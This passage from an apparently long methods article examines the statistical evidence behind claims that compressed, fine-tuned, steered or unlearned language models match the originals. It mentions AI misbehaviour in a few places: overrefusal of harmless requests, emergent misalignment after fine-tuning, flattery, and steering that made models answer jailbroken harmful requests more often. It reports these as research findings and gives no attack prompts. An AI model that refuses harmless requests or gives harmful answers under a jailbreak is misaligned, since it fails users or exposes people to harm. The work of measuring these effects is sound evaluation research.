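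Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show an example of two runs that produced different answers at temperature zero. At this setting a model always picks the most probable token, and many people expect it to give identical output every time. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the answers diverged from that token onwards.

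Reasoning models' scores are particularly prone to vary between runs because these models write thousands of tokens before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of scores was 9.15 points for one small reasoning model and 1.71 points for an ordinary chat model of similar size. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the reasoning model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points.

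If scores vary by 9.15 points across set-ups, two set-ups chosen at random will typically differ by about 13 points, or four problems out of 30. A team that tests the original model on one machine and the compressed version on another could therefore measure a large drop when the model's ability hasn't changed, or miss a real one.

Calculating in 32 bits instead of 16 reduced the reasoning model's spread to zero on AIME'24 and to 0.12 points on MATH500. Yuan and colleagues recommend this for single runs at temperature zero. They also offer a method that uses less memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 for the calculations. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that variation between runs persisted at temperature zero and that more reasoning effort did not reduce it.

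Developers usually run reasoning models at a temperature above zero, which adds sampling randomness on top of rounding errors. Suppose two runs of the same model disagree on 20% of items. On 100 items, the difference between the runs has a standard error of 4.5 points, and its 90% interval extends 7.4 points either way. A parity check with a 2-point margin therefore cannot pass, even when a model is compared with itself.

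Averaging 24 answers per item from each version lowers the standard error from this noise to 0.9 points. Kübler and colleagues also averaged 24 answers to score each item when they tested gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA and the 2025 AIME problems. They then randomly swapped the two versions' scores on each item, 100,000 times, to see how often chance produced a drop as large as the one they observed.

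The original model scored 0.47 points higher on a second run, and the version with an FP8 cache scored 0.16 points lower than the original's first run. Neither difference was close to significant. Cutting the model's context from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered its score by 7.0 points, which the tests detected easily.

### Do flips show damage?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a high flip rate when accuracy holds steady. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argued that much of what compression does to a model doesn't show up in its accuracy. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy generally stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

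The researchers also tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored by GPT-4, and found that models with many flips gave noticeably worse answers. They argue that a compressed model is supposed to imitate the original, so developers should measure its distance from the original as well as its accuracy. The flip rate is an easy way to measure that distance.

Dutta and colleagues explain why flips largely cancel, even though a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Wrong answers are easier to change because the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices tends to be smaller. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had an average gap of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its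 wrong ones, and enough of the changed wrong answers became right to offset many of the losses.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) provides more evidence that compression acts like random noise on close decisions. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. Where the two leading tokens were close, the perturbation pushed the original favourite down about as often as up. The median share of downward pushes, over 372 of these copies, was 50.4%.

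Kübler and colleagues reply that harmless noise also causes flips, so a flip rate alone can't show that a model got worse. They take two loose thresholds from the earlier paper, a 2-point drop in accuracy and a 5% flip rate, and show that both detect degradation poorly. The flip threshold would flag the 8B model with FP8 weights and activations, which lost no measurable accuracy. It would miss the 70B model with 8-bit weights and activations, which flipped only 4.2% of items but had a clearly significant accuracy drop of 0.61 points. On the same 70B model, the FP8 cache flipped 848 items, one more than the 8-bit weights and activations, but its accuracy drop was less than half as large.

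This is a convincing argument against using the flip rate to test for lost accuracy, but it doesn't mean that the flips are just noise. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) separated noise from real effects by running a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,380 items from five benchmarks. Restarting the model flipped 1.38% of graded answers, and sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.72%. Seven speed-up features that shouldn't alter the answers each flipped between 1.47% and 1.78%. An FP8 key-value cache flipped 3.36%, about twice as many.

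Rane then repeated the experiment with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on which requests share a batch. It ran about 4% slower. Restarts, reordered requests and all seven features now produced exactly the same text on all 3,380 items, so every harmless flip disappeared. The FP8 cache still flipped 3.91% of graded answers, so compression had changed those answers.

It was much less clear whether the FP8 cache had lowered accuracy. In the ordinary set-up, it had 63 gains and 61 losses against one run of the original. In the noise-free set-up, accuracy fell by 0.47 points, with a 90% interval from a drop of 1.02 to a gain of 0.11. Because the interval extends just past a 1-point drop, the experiment couldn't establish parity within a 1-point margin, even with thousands of items and no run-to-run noise.

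A team that wants to subtract the noise has to measure it more than once. Pairs of identical restarts in Rane's ordinary set-up differed on 25 to 62 items. When the noise estimate came only from the pair with the fewest differences, Rane's check failed an unchanged model. Rane recommends at least three runs of the original model, including some with the requests reordered.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) found a similar pattern in two models built to choose from fixed lists of options. On 2,400 questions, restarts and changes of software or batch size changed up to 0.92% of the choices, while quantization changed between 0.88% and 5.79%. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another. The effect of the mildest 8-bit quantization was hard to distinguish from the largest source of noise, but the 4-bit versions changed many more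 choices than any source of noise did.

On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model got 436 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 430 right that the original had missed. That is a net loss of six questions, and the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a drop of 0.20 percentage points to a gain of 0.16. This is strong evidence that the two models are about equally accurate, but the 866 questions on which their results differed are equally strong evidence that they behave differently.

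The remaining question is whether distance from the original predicts harm that the benchmark didn't measure, as the MT-Bench results suggest. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) compared 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another, measuring distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each next token. Over the whole range of compression, versions further from the original scored lower on benchmarks, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant.

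This may explain much of the disagreement. Harsh compression causes many flips and also makes answers worse, so flips and quality loss rise together in studies that include badly damaged models. Parity claims usually concern mild changes, where a larger distance mostly means the models disagree more and gives little information about which is better.

Some users care about changes in individual responses even when the overall score stays the same. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, report that quantization flipped up to 21% of responses between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose reporting the share of items that both versions get right, for much the same reason.

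In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtic and Alistarh (2026) call a model "task-lossless" if its benchmark accuracy stays within sampling error of the original's, and "distribution-lossless" if it produces practically the same range of outputs as the original.

### Leaving out items that rarely flip

Only flips count in McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing items that are unlikely to flip. Nobody knows in advance which items will flip, so they looked for items on which the original model was unsure. They ran the 8B Llama ten times on a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answer, with enough randomness to flip about 20% of items per run. They then removed the 5,604 of 12,032 items that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

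Of the 2,472 real flips the 4-bit version produced on the full benchmark, 2,116 remained after the trimming. For the FP8 cache, 1,662 of 1,864 remained. Removing 5,604 items should leave 6,428, but the paper reports 6,807. If 6,807 is correct, a team would keep 86% to 89% of the flips while running 57% of the items.

That saving is worthwhile for somebody who tests many versions of one model, but not for a single comparison, because the ten preliminary runs require 120,320 answers and each later test saves only about 5,000. If every answer takes the same amount of compute, the method starts to reduce total compute after about 22 versions.

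The 4-bit version changed the grade on 356 of the items that supposedly "never flip", and the FP8 cache changed it on 202. Trimming these items does little harm if the missed flips are balanced between losses and gains, but it matters a great deal if they are mostly losses, which the trimming makes more likely for some kinds of change.

Compression mainly changes low-confidence answers. In the smaller model that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, questions with a top probability below 0.7 made up 16% of the set but contained at least 86% of the flips for every compressed version. Other changes can destroy high-confidence answers, and unlearning is designed to do so. Suppose the original model always answers 300 virology questions correctly, and unlearning makes it miss all of them. Its score on the full MMLU-Pro would fall by 2.5 points, but the trimmed benchmark would contain none of those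 questions and could show no drop.

A trimmed benchmark also needs a different margin. A net loss of 2 points on the full MMLU-Pro is about 241 items, or 3.5% of the 6,807 that remain after trimming. This conversion assumes that gains and losses cancel on the removed items. Trimming therefore makes it possible to look for damage from further compression of a familiar model with fewer items, but a claim of parity on the full benchmark also needs evidence about the removed items.

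### Two compression methods and five random draws

Each comparison so far has involved one compressed model, but developers often claim more broadly that a compression method is harmless or as good as a rival method. Singh tested how well one compressed copy can support such a claim, using two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ.

Both methods round the weights to 4 bits and use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to round them. Singh drew five samples of 128 passages each from the same collection of web text and gave both methods the same samples. Singh tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU and on 1,000 GSM8K items, for a total of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Singh set the rules for judging the results in advance.

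In five of the eight combinations, whether GPTQ or AWQ scored higher depended on the calibration sample. In seven of the eight, at least one method's accuracy varied across calibration samples by at least as much as the average gap between the methods. The exception was the smallest model on GSM8K, where the methods were 9.7 points apart and neither varied by more than 3.3.

The standard for a reversal was low, because even if two methods were equally good on average, chance alone would produce at least one reversal in five draws about 94% of the time. The experiment shows that the gaps between GPTQ and AWQ were often small compared with the effect of the draw, but not that the choice of method never matters. Averages over the five draws were steadier than single results. When Singh resampled draws and items together, the ranking of the averages reversed less than 5% of the time in six of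 the eight combinations, although five draws are too few to determine how many a developer would need.

The GSM8K results are harder to interpret because 1,000 items were too few to separate the methods reliably. On the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, GPTQ averaged 74.3% and AWQ 73.7%, and their results differed on 17.7% of the items. In three of the four GSM8K comparisons, the average gap was no more than 1.25 standard errors. The MMLU results are clearer. The variation between draws was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of items, so running more questions would have done little to show which method was better.

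A parity test on one compressed file is good evidence about that file, and may be all a developer needs if they release only that file. But on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPTQ's MMLU accuracy varied by up to 4.0 points across the five text samples. If one file passes a test with a 2-point margin, another made by the same method from a different text sample could easily fail it.

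## Evidence from fine-tuning and safety interventions

Fine-tuning, steering and unlearning are meant to change certain answers, so a claim of no degradation means that everything else stayed the same. This is harder to check than the effect of compression, which is meant to leave all answers unchanged and mostly alters those the model was unsure about. The side effects of fine-tuning, steering or unlearning may be large but confined to a few subjects or situations, for which a general benchmark has few items or none. A curated subset may also mislead because the altered model may no longer behave like the models used to choose its items.

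### Local damage in a general average

Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points in one of MMLU's 57 subjects and does not change it in the other 56. If every subject counts equally, the average falls by 20/57, or 0.35 points. If four related subjects each fell by 20 points, the average would fall by 1.4 points, and the model could still correctly pass a test that allows a 2-point drop in the average.

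A hundred items spread evenly over MMLU put fewer than two in each subject. If the damage is confined to one subject, where the model has lost a fifth of the items and gained none, two items drawn from that subject will both be unaffected 64% of the time, and the subset will not show the damage. Running more items helps little. If 5% of items flip between correct and incorrect, a team would need about 25,000 random items to detect a true drop of 0.35 points 80% of the time, which is more than the 14,042 in MMLU.

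The same 100 items would be more than enough to detect the damage if they all came from the damaged subject. A model that lost 25 correct answers and gained five would show a drop of about four standard errors. Sampling by subject makes use of this, but the team has to know which subject is likely to be damaged.

*Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) reports results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning. Its HellaSwag score barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.6%, but its GSM8K score fell from 33.5% to 3.7%. A team that checked only HellaSwag would have had good evidence that the model's commonsense reasoning had not degraded, but would have missed the loss of nearly all its ability to do school mathematics.

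Researchers have often tested interventions with only a few questions per subject. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), an influential early steering paper, sampled ten questions from each MMLU subject and concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used four per subject, 228 in all, to check four model families after fine-tuning on insecure code. Such fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

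The check on those 228 items was more careful than most, with ten answers per question and paired confidence intervals. It found no statistically detectable loss, but accuracy fell by about 2.3 points in two of the four families. The 95% intervals for those drops include zero, so if they are roughly symmetrical, they also extend to a drop of about 4.6 points or more. The check was enough to show that the models hadn't broken down altogether, which was its purpose, but it couldn't show that accuracy stayed within 2 points of its original level.

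Small tests are much better at detecting broad damage. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested eight fine-tuned models on MetaBench, a condensed suite covering six standard benchmarks. GSM8K accuracy fell significantly in six of the eight models, by 25 points in the smallest and 12 in one with 14 billion parameters. The tool-planning models that Shemla and colleagues trained also got much worse. On 100 general questions, one version of Google's Gemma fell from 84% to 67%, with 21 answers changing from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the training had done no net harm, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tries.

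A difference of two questions out of the same 100 is too small to support a finer comparison that Shemla and colleagues make between two versions of Gemma. The version with fewer trained parameters scored 69%, and they suggest that it may be preferable where general reasoning matters.

### Whether the anchors still fit

Polo and colleagues anticipated that unusual models might be a problem for tinyBenchmarks, so they collected 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology and finance. They estimated each model's MMLU score from a subset and compared the errors with those for randomly chosen models. The errors were clearly larger for the specialised models when the subset was chosen by raw patterns of right and wrong answers. They were only slightly larger when it was chosen using IRT, which is one reason tinyBenchmarks uses that method.

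This is reassuring for somebody who wants a rough score for a specialised model, but it is weaker evidence for a parity claim because it concerns each model's score, not how fine-tuning changed that score. The 40 models were also built to be good at something, and a model trained to improve at biology may fit the familiar patterns better than one trained to unlearn virology. Polo and colleagues warn that a model may fail easy questions but answer hard ones, and suggest that major changes in architecture or training data might cause this. Unlearning could easily cause it too, since it can remove easy facts about a forbidden subject while leaving the model able to answer hard questions about everything else.

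The Angular Steering study relied on the same kind of anchors to represent steered models. The 40 specialised models are not a direct test of this, because their developers fine-tuned them rather than steering them.

Psychometricians call the underlying problem differential item functioning, which occurs when an item is harder or easier for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. A history question that depends on knowing the rules of cricket might be an example. In the IRT formula behind tinyBenchmarks, such an item would need a different α or β for each group.

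Suppose unlearning lowers a model's chance of answering each of 200 virology questions correctly from 80% to 30% and leaves its other abilities unchanged. β would have to rise by about 2.2 for each of these questions to fit the altered model, but the p-IRT estimate holds β fixed. If none of the 200 questions is in the subset, the estimate still predicts an 80% chance for each and understates the drop in the model's MMLU score by about 0.7 points.

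It is unclear how often items shift in this way after an intervention, but two recent studies measured how often they shift between languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of about 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, difficulty differed significantly from English for 48.3% of the mathematics items tested and 31.8% of the MMLU items. The average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

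Difficulty was nevertheless the most stable item property. On the mathematics benchmark, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings of the items. This difference in stability affected how well subsets worked even within one language. When Dhar and colleagues kept half of the MMLU items and ranked held-out models, subsets chosen by difficulty alone reproduced the ranking from the full benchmark almost perfectly. Choosing by both difficulty and discrimination lowered the typical correlation to 0.83. The anchors in tinyBenchmarks also depend on both kinds of property, but they are chosen by clustering, not by this study's selection rule.

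The other study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), applied the idea to harmful requests. It tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and split each failure rate into the model's general safety, the difficulty of the language, and a gap specific to each prompt in each language. Some of these gaps did not show in the overall failure rates, including a few caused by severe mistranslations.

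Both studies changed the items and kept the models the same, so their percentages can't be applied to fine-tuning, which changes the model instead. A comparable study of interventions would need many altered copies of the model, because researchers can't tell a shifted item from an ordinary flip using one copy's answer to one question.

### Steering that passes general tests

Some interventions do harm that general knowledge questions don't test for. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé studied steering meant to reduce overrefusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, they tested whether the steered models still responded safely to plainly harmful requests,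 both with and without a jailbreak (text written to get round a model's safeguards) before the request.

The table gives the changes in percentage points for PartialOR, a method designed to reduce overrefusal without weakening refusal of harmful requests.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |
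| Qwen 7B | −2 | −2 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama 3B | +2 | +4 | +1 | −9 |
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 0 | +4 | −10 |

Resistance to jailbreaks fell by between 5 and 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model, but someone who looked only at the first three columns of results would probably approve these models. Goyal and Daumé offer the plausible explanation that the model represents a harmful request with a jailbreak much as it represents a harmless one. A change that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests would then also make it more likely to answer the disguised harmful ones.

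Whether a team would find this degradation depended mainly on which benchmark it ran, rather than on sample size. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, safe responses to jailbreaks fell from 55% to 30%. Even 100 independent jailbreak prompts would have shown that drop clearly, but no number of MMLU questions would have revealed it.

Goyal and Daumé also measured general performance, using 500 questions per test, and report that no method caused a significant fall on MMLU or GSM8K, except one that lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. But three of the "non-significant" MMLU changes are falls of 7 or 8 points. In an ordinary unpaired test on 500 questions, a fall from 55% to 48% would be 2.2 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for significance, so their test must have been stricter or measured something else, such as variation between their three runs. Gemma's GSM8K score couldn't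 fall because the original model already scored zero under the required answer format, so the unchanged score isn't evidence that steering did no harm. Goyal and Daumé say that more lenient grading gave comparable scores with and without steering.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also found that steering made jailbreaks more successful. To argue that steering itself caused this, rather than general damage to the model, the paper describes scores on MMLU and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA as "virtually unchanged". In 10 of the 12 sets of scores in its table, the largest change at any steering strength was below 4 points. In the other two, it was 8.5 and 12.3 points, so those scores don't rule out general damage.

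The loss of safety may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* traces it to a part of the steering vector that contributes little to the intended effect, and describes a way to remove that part. A developer who used the method would still need a jailbreak test to know whether it had worked.

Developers commonly try several steering strengths and keep one that seems effective and harmless, which favours settings that did well by chance on the items used. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured this effect by choosing settings that stayed within a fixed limit on capability loss and then testing them on new data. Of the chosen settings that involved any steering, only 37.5% still met a 1% limit, and 72.7% still met a 3% limit.

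Automated searches can have the same problem on a larger scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that search for fixes to problems such as flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Its capability check includes 300 MMLU questions, drawn at random once and reused for every method and model. This makes the methods comparable, and the paper reports 95% intervals. But the more candidates a search tests on the same 300 questions, the more likely it is that part of the winner's score is due to those particular questions. Testing the final candidate on a new random sample would remove that advantage.

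### Safety after fine-tuning

Safety scores can be as hard to interpret as capability scores. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. They define capability as accuracy on the task the model was trained for, which usually rose.

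Harmless fine-tuning weakened safety in some cases and improved it in others. After training on GSM8K, the smallest Llama model's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 10% to 36%, and the share of its responses judged harmful rose from 9.4% to 11.2%. The same training raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 58% to 73% and reduced its share of harmful responses from 27.0% to 8.5%.

The choice of prompts could determine whether a developer found an improvement or a decline in safety. After GSM8K training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer harmful responses than the original on the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench, but more on 500 prompts from BeaverTails.

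The program that judged the responses also made mistakes. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge called many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The smaller Qwen model's measured harmfulness rate rose from 27% to 49% after training on the ARC science questions, at least partly for this reason. Adding more prompts would have made the measured rate more precise but would not have removed this error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of responses alongside their safety.

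Research on emergent misalignment began with an even smaller test, which had eight questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on those questions could have quite different profiles across eight kinds of misbehaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replaced the eight questions with 240 prompts in eight categories, partly to gain statistical power.

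The number of questions needed depends on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimated the smallest change in a model's rate of aligned answers that its test would detect 80% of the time. With 30 basic questions, the test could detect a change of about 3 points in one model whose answers varied little. Detecting a 5-point change in other models would take 50 to 140 questions. The test used a copy fine-tuned without harmful data as its baseline, which separates the effect of the harmful data from that of fine-tuning in general. A developer checking whether a released model is safe would instead compare it with the model before fine-tuning, since users will experience both effects.

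### Parity claims about safety interventions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of language models by filtering their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. The stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the abstract reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities".

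The evidence for that phrase comes from MMLU, HellaSwag and two other general benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues also reported MMLU separately for biology-related subjects and for the rest, which many intervention studies neglect to do. A filter aimed at biological threats could well remove ordinary biology too, and an overall average would have made the loss look smaller.

The main text gives neither a margin nor confidence intervals for the general scores, but the benchmarks' precision can be roughly estimated. MMLU has about 13,300 questions outside the biology-related subjects and about 700 within them. If one of two separately trained models were right and the other wrong on 30% of the questions in each group, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 0.8 points either way outside biology and 3.4 points within it. Nearly equal scores could therefore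 support a claim of parity within about a point for general knowledge, but only a much looser claim for biology.

The paper describes its results inconsistently. It reports "no observed degradation", but one caption calls general capabilities "unaffected" and another mentions "similarly minor effects". The first phrase means that the researchers found no degradation in their tests, while the last implies a small change. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one size of model, without the usual training to follow instructions, so the result may not carry over to a finished product.

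Preventative steering pushes a model towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the training data shift it less in that direction. The researchers first measured general capability with MMLU, which left open whether steering would interfere with learning from useful data. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, they tested this by teaching a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended.

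Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to make things up. Preventative steering strong enough to return that tendency to its original level left MMLU accuracy intact, but accuracy on the new facts was 79%. The researchers call this a minor side effect, and it is much smaller than the effect of steering the model after training, which cut accuracy to 37%. Still, the model failed to learn about 140 facts it would otherwise have learned, and MMLU couldn't have detected this because it contains none of them. In a second experiment, on medical data that didn't encourage bad traits, steering had a negligible effect on MMLU. The researchers rightly limit that conclusion to harm "as measured by MMLU".

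*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that its benchmark tests "show no measurable shift but have limited precision". It altered four Gemma models to stop them repeating themselves, then tested each on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks not used to choose the alteration. It left out MMLU because a length limit was cutting off the models' answers. The 95% intervals for all 12 pairs of model and benchmark include zero. The largest fall was 3.4 points, with an interval from a drop of 8.4 to a gain of 1.6.

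That wording matches the evidence, because a one-sided test at the 5% level could rule out a 2-point drop in only two of the 12 comparisons. The intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent. The paper notes that paired intervals would be narrower, so a paired analysis of the recorded answers may give stronger evidence of parity than the published table does.

### No failures in a few hundred prompts

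Safety tests often use 100 to 500 prompts, and a well-trained model may respond safely to all of them. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of prompts. The table shows this limit, along with the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get a perfect score.

| Prompts, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of a perfect score at a 0.5% failure rate |
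|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% |

Suppose an intervention raises a model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. On a test of 100 prompts, the original model has a 90% chance of a perfect score and the altered model has a 61% chance, so the most likely result is that both pass every prompt. Yet a service that receives 10,000 such requests would go from about 10 harmful responses to about 50. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, a team would need a perfect score on about 3,000 prompts.

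When the original model already fails sometimes, the team can count gains and losses as it would for any other benchmark. If the altered model newly fails on 8% of prompts and newly passes on 3%, its failure rate rises by 5 points. A one-sided paired test on 200 prompts would detect this about 70% of the time. That detection rate is respectable, but a 5-point rise would double the failure rate of a model that started at 5%.

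These limits assume that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter and that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, a perfect score on 500 prompts rules out only failure rates above 1.2%. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 jailbreak tests combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 requests, so they provide much less information than 2,500 unrelated prompts would.

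People who want a harmful answer can also try again. A perfect score on 500 prompts doesn't rule out a 0.6% chance of success per attempt. If that were the chance and attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

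## What published parity claims and live services show

Controlled experiments show how much damage a small test can miss, but not how developers support their published parity claims or what happens when a harmful change reaches users. Singh examined public records of individual answers from compressed models and developers' claims about those models. The best evidence on models in daily use comes from a few incidents in which changes passed the developer's tests and then made the service worse.

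### Flip rates in public records

Singh's survey covers 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on a single task, using already published answers from both. The older 1,398 come from the Open LLM Leaderboard and mostly involve models from 2023 that volunteers had compressed. The newer 309 involve Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, which the vendor Red Hat compressed and tested itself.

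Singh counted an item only if both models had received exactly the same prompt. In 36 other cases, the two published runs had no usable items in common, so comparing their leaderboard scores meant comparing results on different questions.

| | Older group | Newer group |
|---|---|---|
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median size of the net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
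| Detectably different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

Across both groups, the median flip rate was 12%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the compressed model got exactly the same score as its original, but in 128 of these it got different items right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, the compressed model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others. Singh warns that exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a set that small.

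The ratio of flips to net change was about 5.2 in each group, and Singh takes this to mean that net change understates the effects of newer and older compression methods by the same factor. But the ratio also depends on the number of questions. Most comparisons in the newer group use tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which usually have 250 questions. At that size, with a 4.8% flip rate and no true change in accuracy, chance alone would produce a median net change of about 0.9 points, which is what Singh measured. On a larger benchmark, the same flip rate would probably come with a smaller net change and therefore a higher ratio, so developers can't assume that the ratio will be about five on other benchmarks.

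The flip rates themselves are more useful for planning a paired comparison. The table gives their median and the range of the middle half of comparisons for seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Group | Comparisons | Median flip rate | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Older | 1,311 | 14.0% | 9.3–25.9% |
| GSM8K | Older | 24 | 7.7% | 4.0–19.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Older | 17 | 7.9% | 7.2–9.9% |
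| HellaSwag | Older | 23 | 4.5% | 3.1–9.9% |
| MATH | Newer | 56 | 14.1% | 10.7–16.9% |
| GPQA | Newer | 24 | 4.8% | 3.5–6.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Newer | 192 | 4.4% | 2.4–6.0% |

Singh points out that MMLU has a much higher flip rate than GPQA even though GPQA is harder. As the paired formula implies, a benchmark's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how many items a parity check needs. The size of the gap is less reliable, because all the MMLU comparisons come from the older group and all the GPQA comparisons from the newer one. Some of the gap probably reflects the newer group's gentler compression and larger models. A developer who has compressed a recent model would do better to measure its flip rate than to assume 14% for MMLU.

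Changing the test software's settings can flip as many answers as compressing the model. In a small exploratory study, Singh kept one 1.5-billion-parameter model fixed and varied these settings. Each change flipped 0.84 to 1.59 times as many answers as compression did on average.

### Why most comparisons were inconclusive

About 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within 2 points. A typical task in the newer group has 250 questions and a 4.8% flip rate, so 12 answers flip. If six are losses and six are gains, the scores tie, but the 90% interval extends 2.3 points either way, so the model fails the 2-point equivalence test. To show a significant difference, at least ten of the 12 flips would have to go in the same direction. Any split between six–six and nine–three, inclusive, leaves the comparison unresolved.

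The inconclusive share is larger in the newer group because far fewer of its models were detectably different from their originals. The share that passed the equivalence test more than tripled. Eight comparisons in the older group and three in the newer were both detectably different and equivalent within 2 points, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100.

These shares depend heavily on how Singh divided the benchmarks. Nearly all the older comparisons are individual MMLU subjects, which average 246 questions. Developers normally report a score for the whole of MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. At a 14% flip rate, the 90% interval for that score extends only about half a point either way. The 69% inconclusive share fairly describes tests of compressed models on a couple of hundred questions, so it is directly relevant to small subsets, but it doesn't describe published benchmark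 scores in general.

The survey's population is also unusual. The older group includes a model only if someone chose to submit both its original and compressed versions to the leaderboard, and the newer group contains one vendor's tests of its own products. An early version of the survey left out many comparisons because of two programming errors. One of the errors mostly removed models that people later retested. Singh found both errors by rebuilding ten comparisons from the written protocol instead of rerunning the original code. Correcting them raised the share of detectable differences in the older group from 17.5% to 26.5%, so the results are quite sensitive to which records the survey includes. Singh published both versions.

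### Sixteen published claims

Singh also audited what developers had written about their own compressed models. Singh searched papers on compression methods, official model cards (the descriptions developers publish with a model) and documentation for software that runs compressed models. Singh fixed a list of trigger phrases in advance and included every claim that a compressed model was equivalent to its original or negligibly different from it. The search found 17 claims, but Singh later dropped one because the recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

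None of the 16 remaining sources declared a margin before testing. Ten made the claim only in words, such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result. One vendor document noted that users might differ in how much accuracy loss they tolerate, but it didn't suggest a margin.

None of the sources provides item-by-item answers for the tasks behind its claim, though three Red Hat model cards provide them for other tasks. Without these answers, an outsider can't count how many changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, no matter how many items the developer ran. The files usually take up only a few megabytes.

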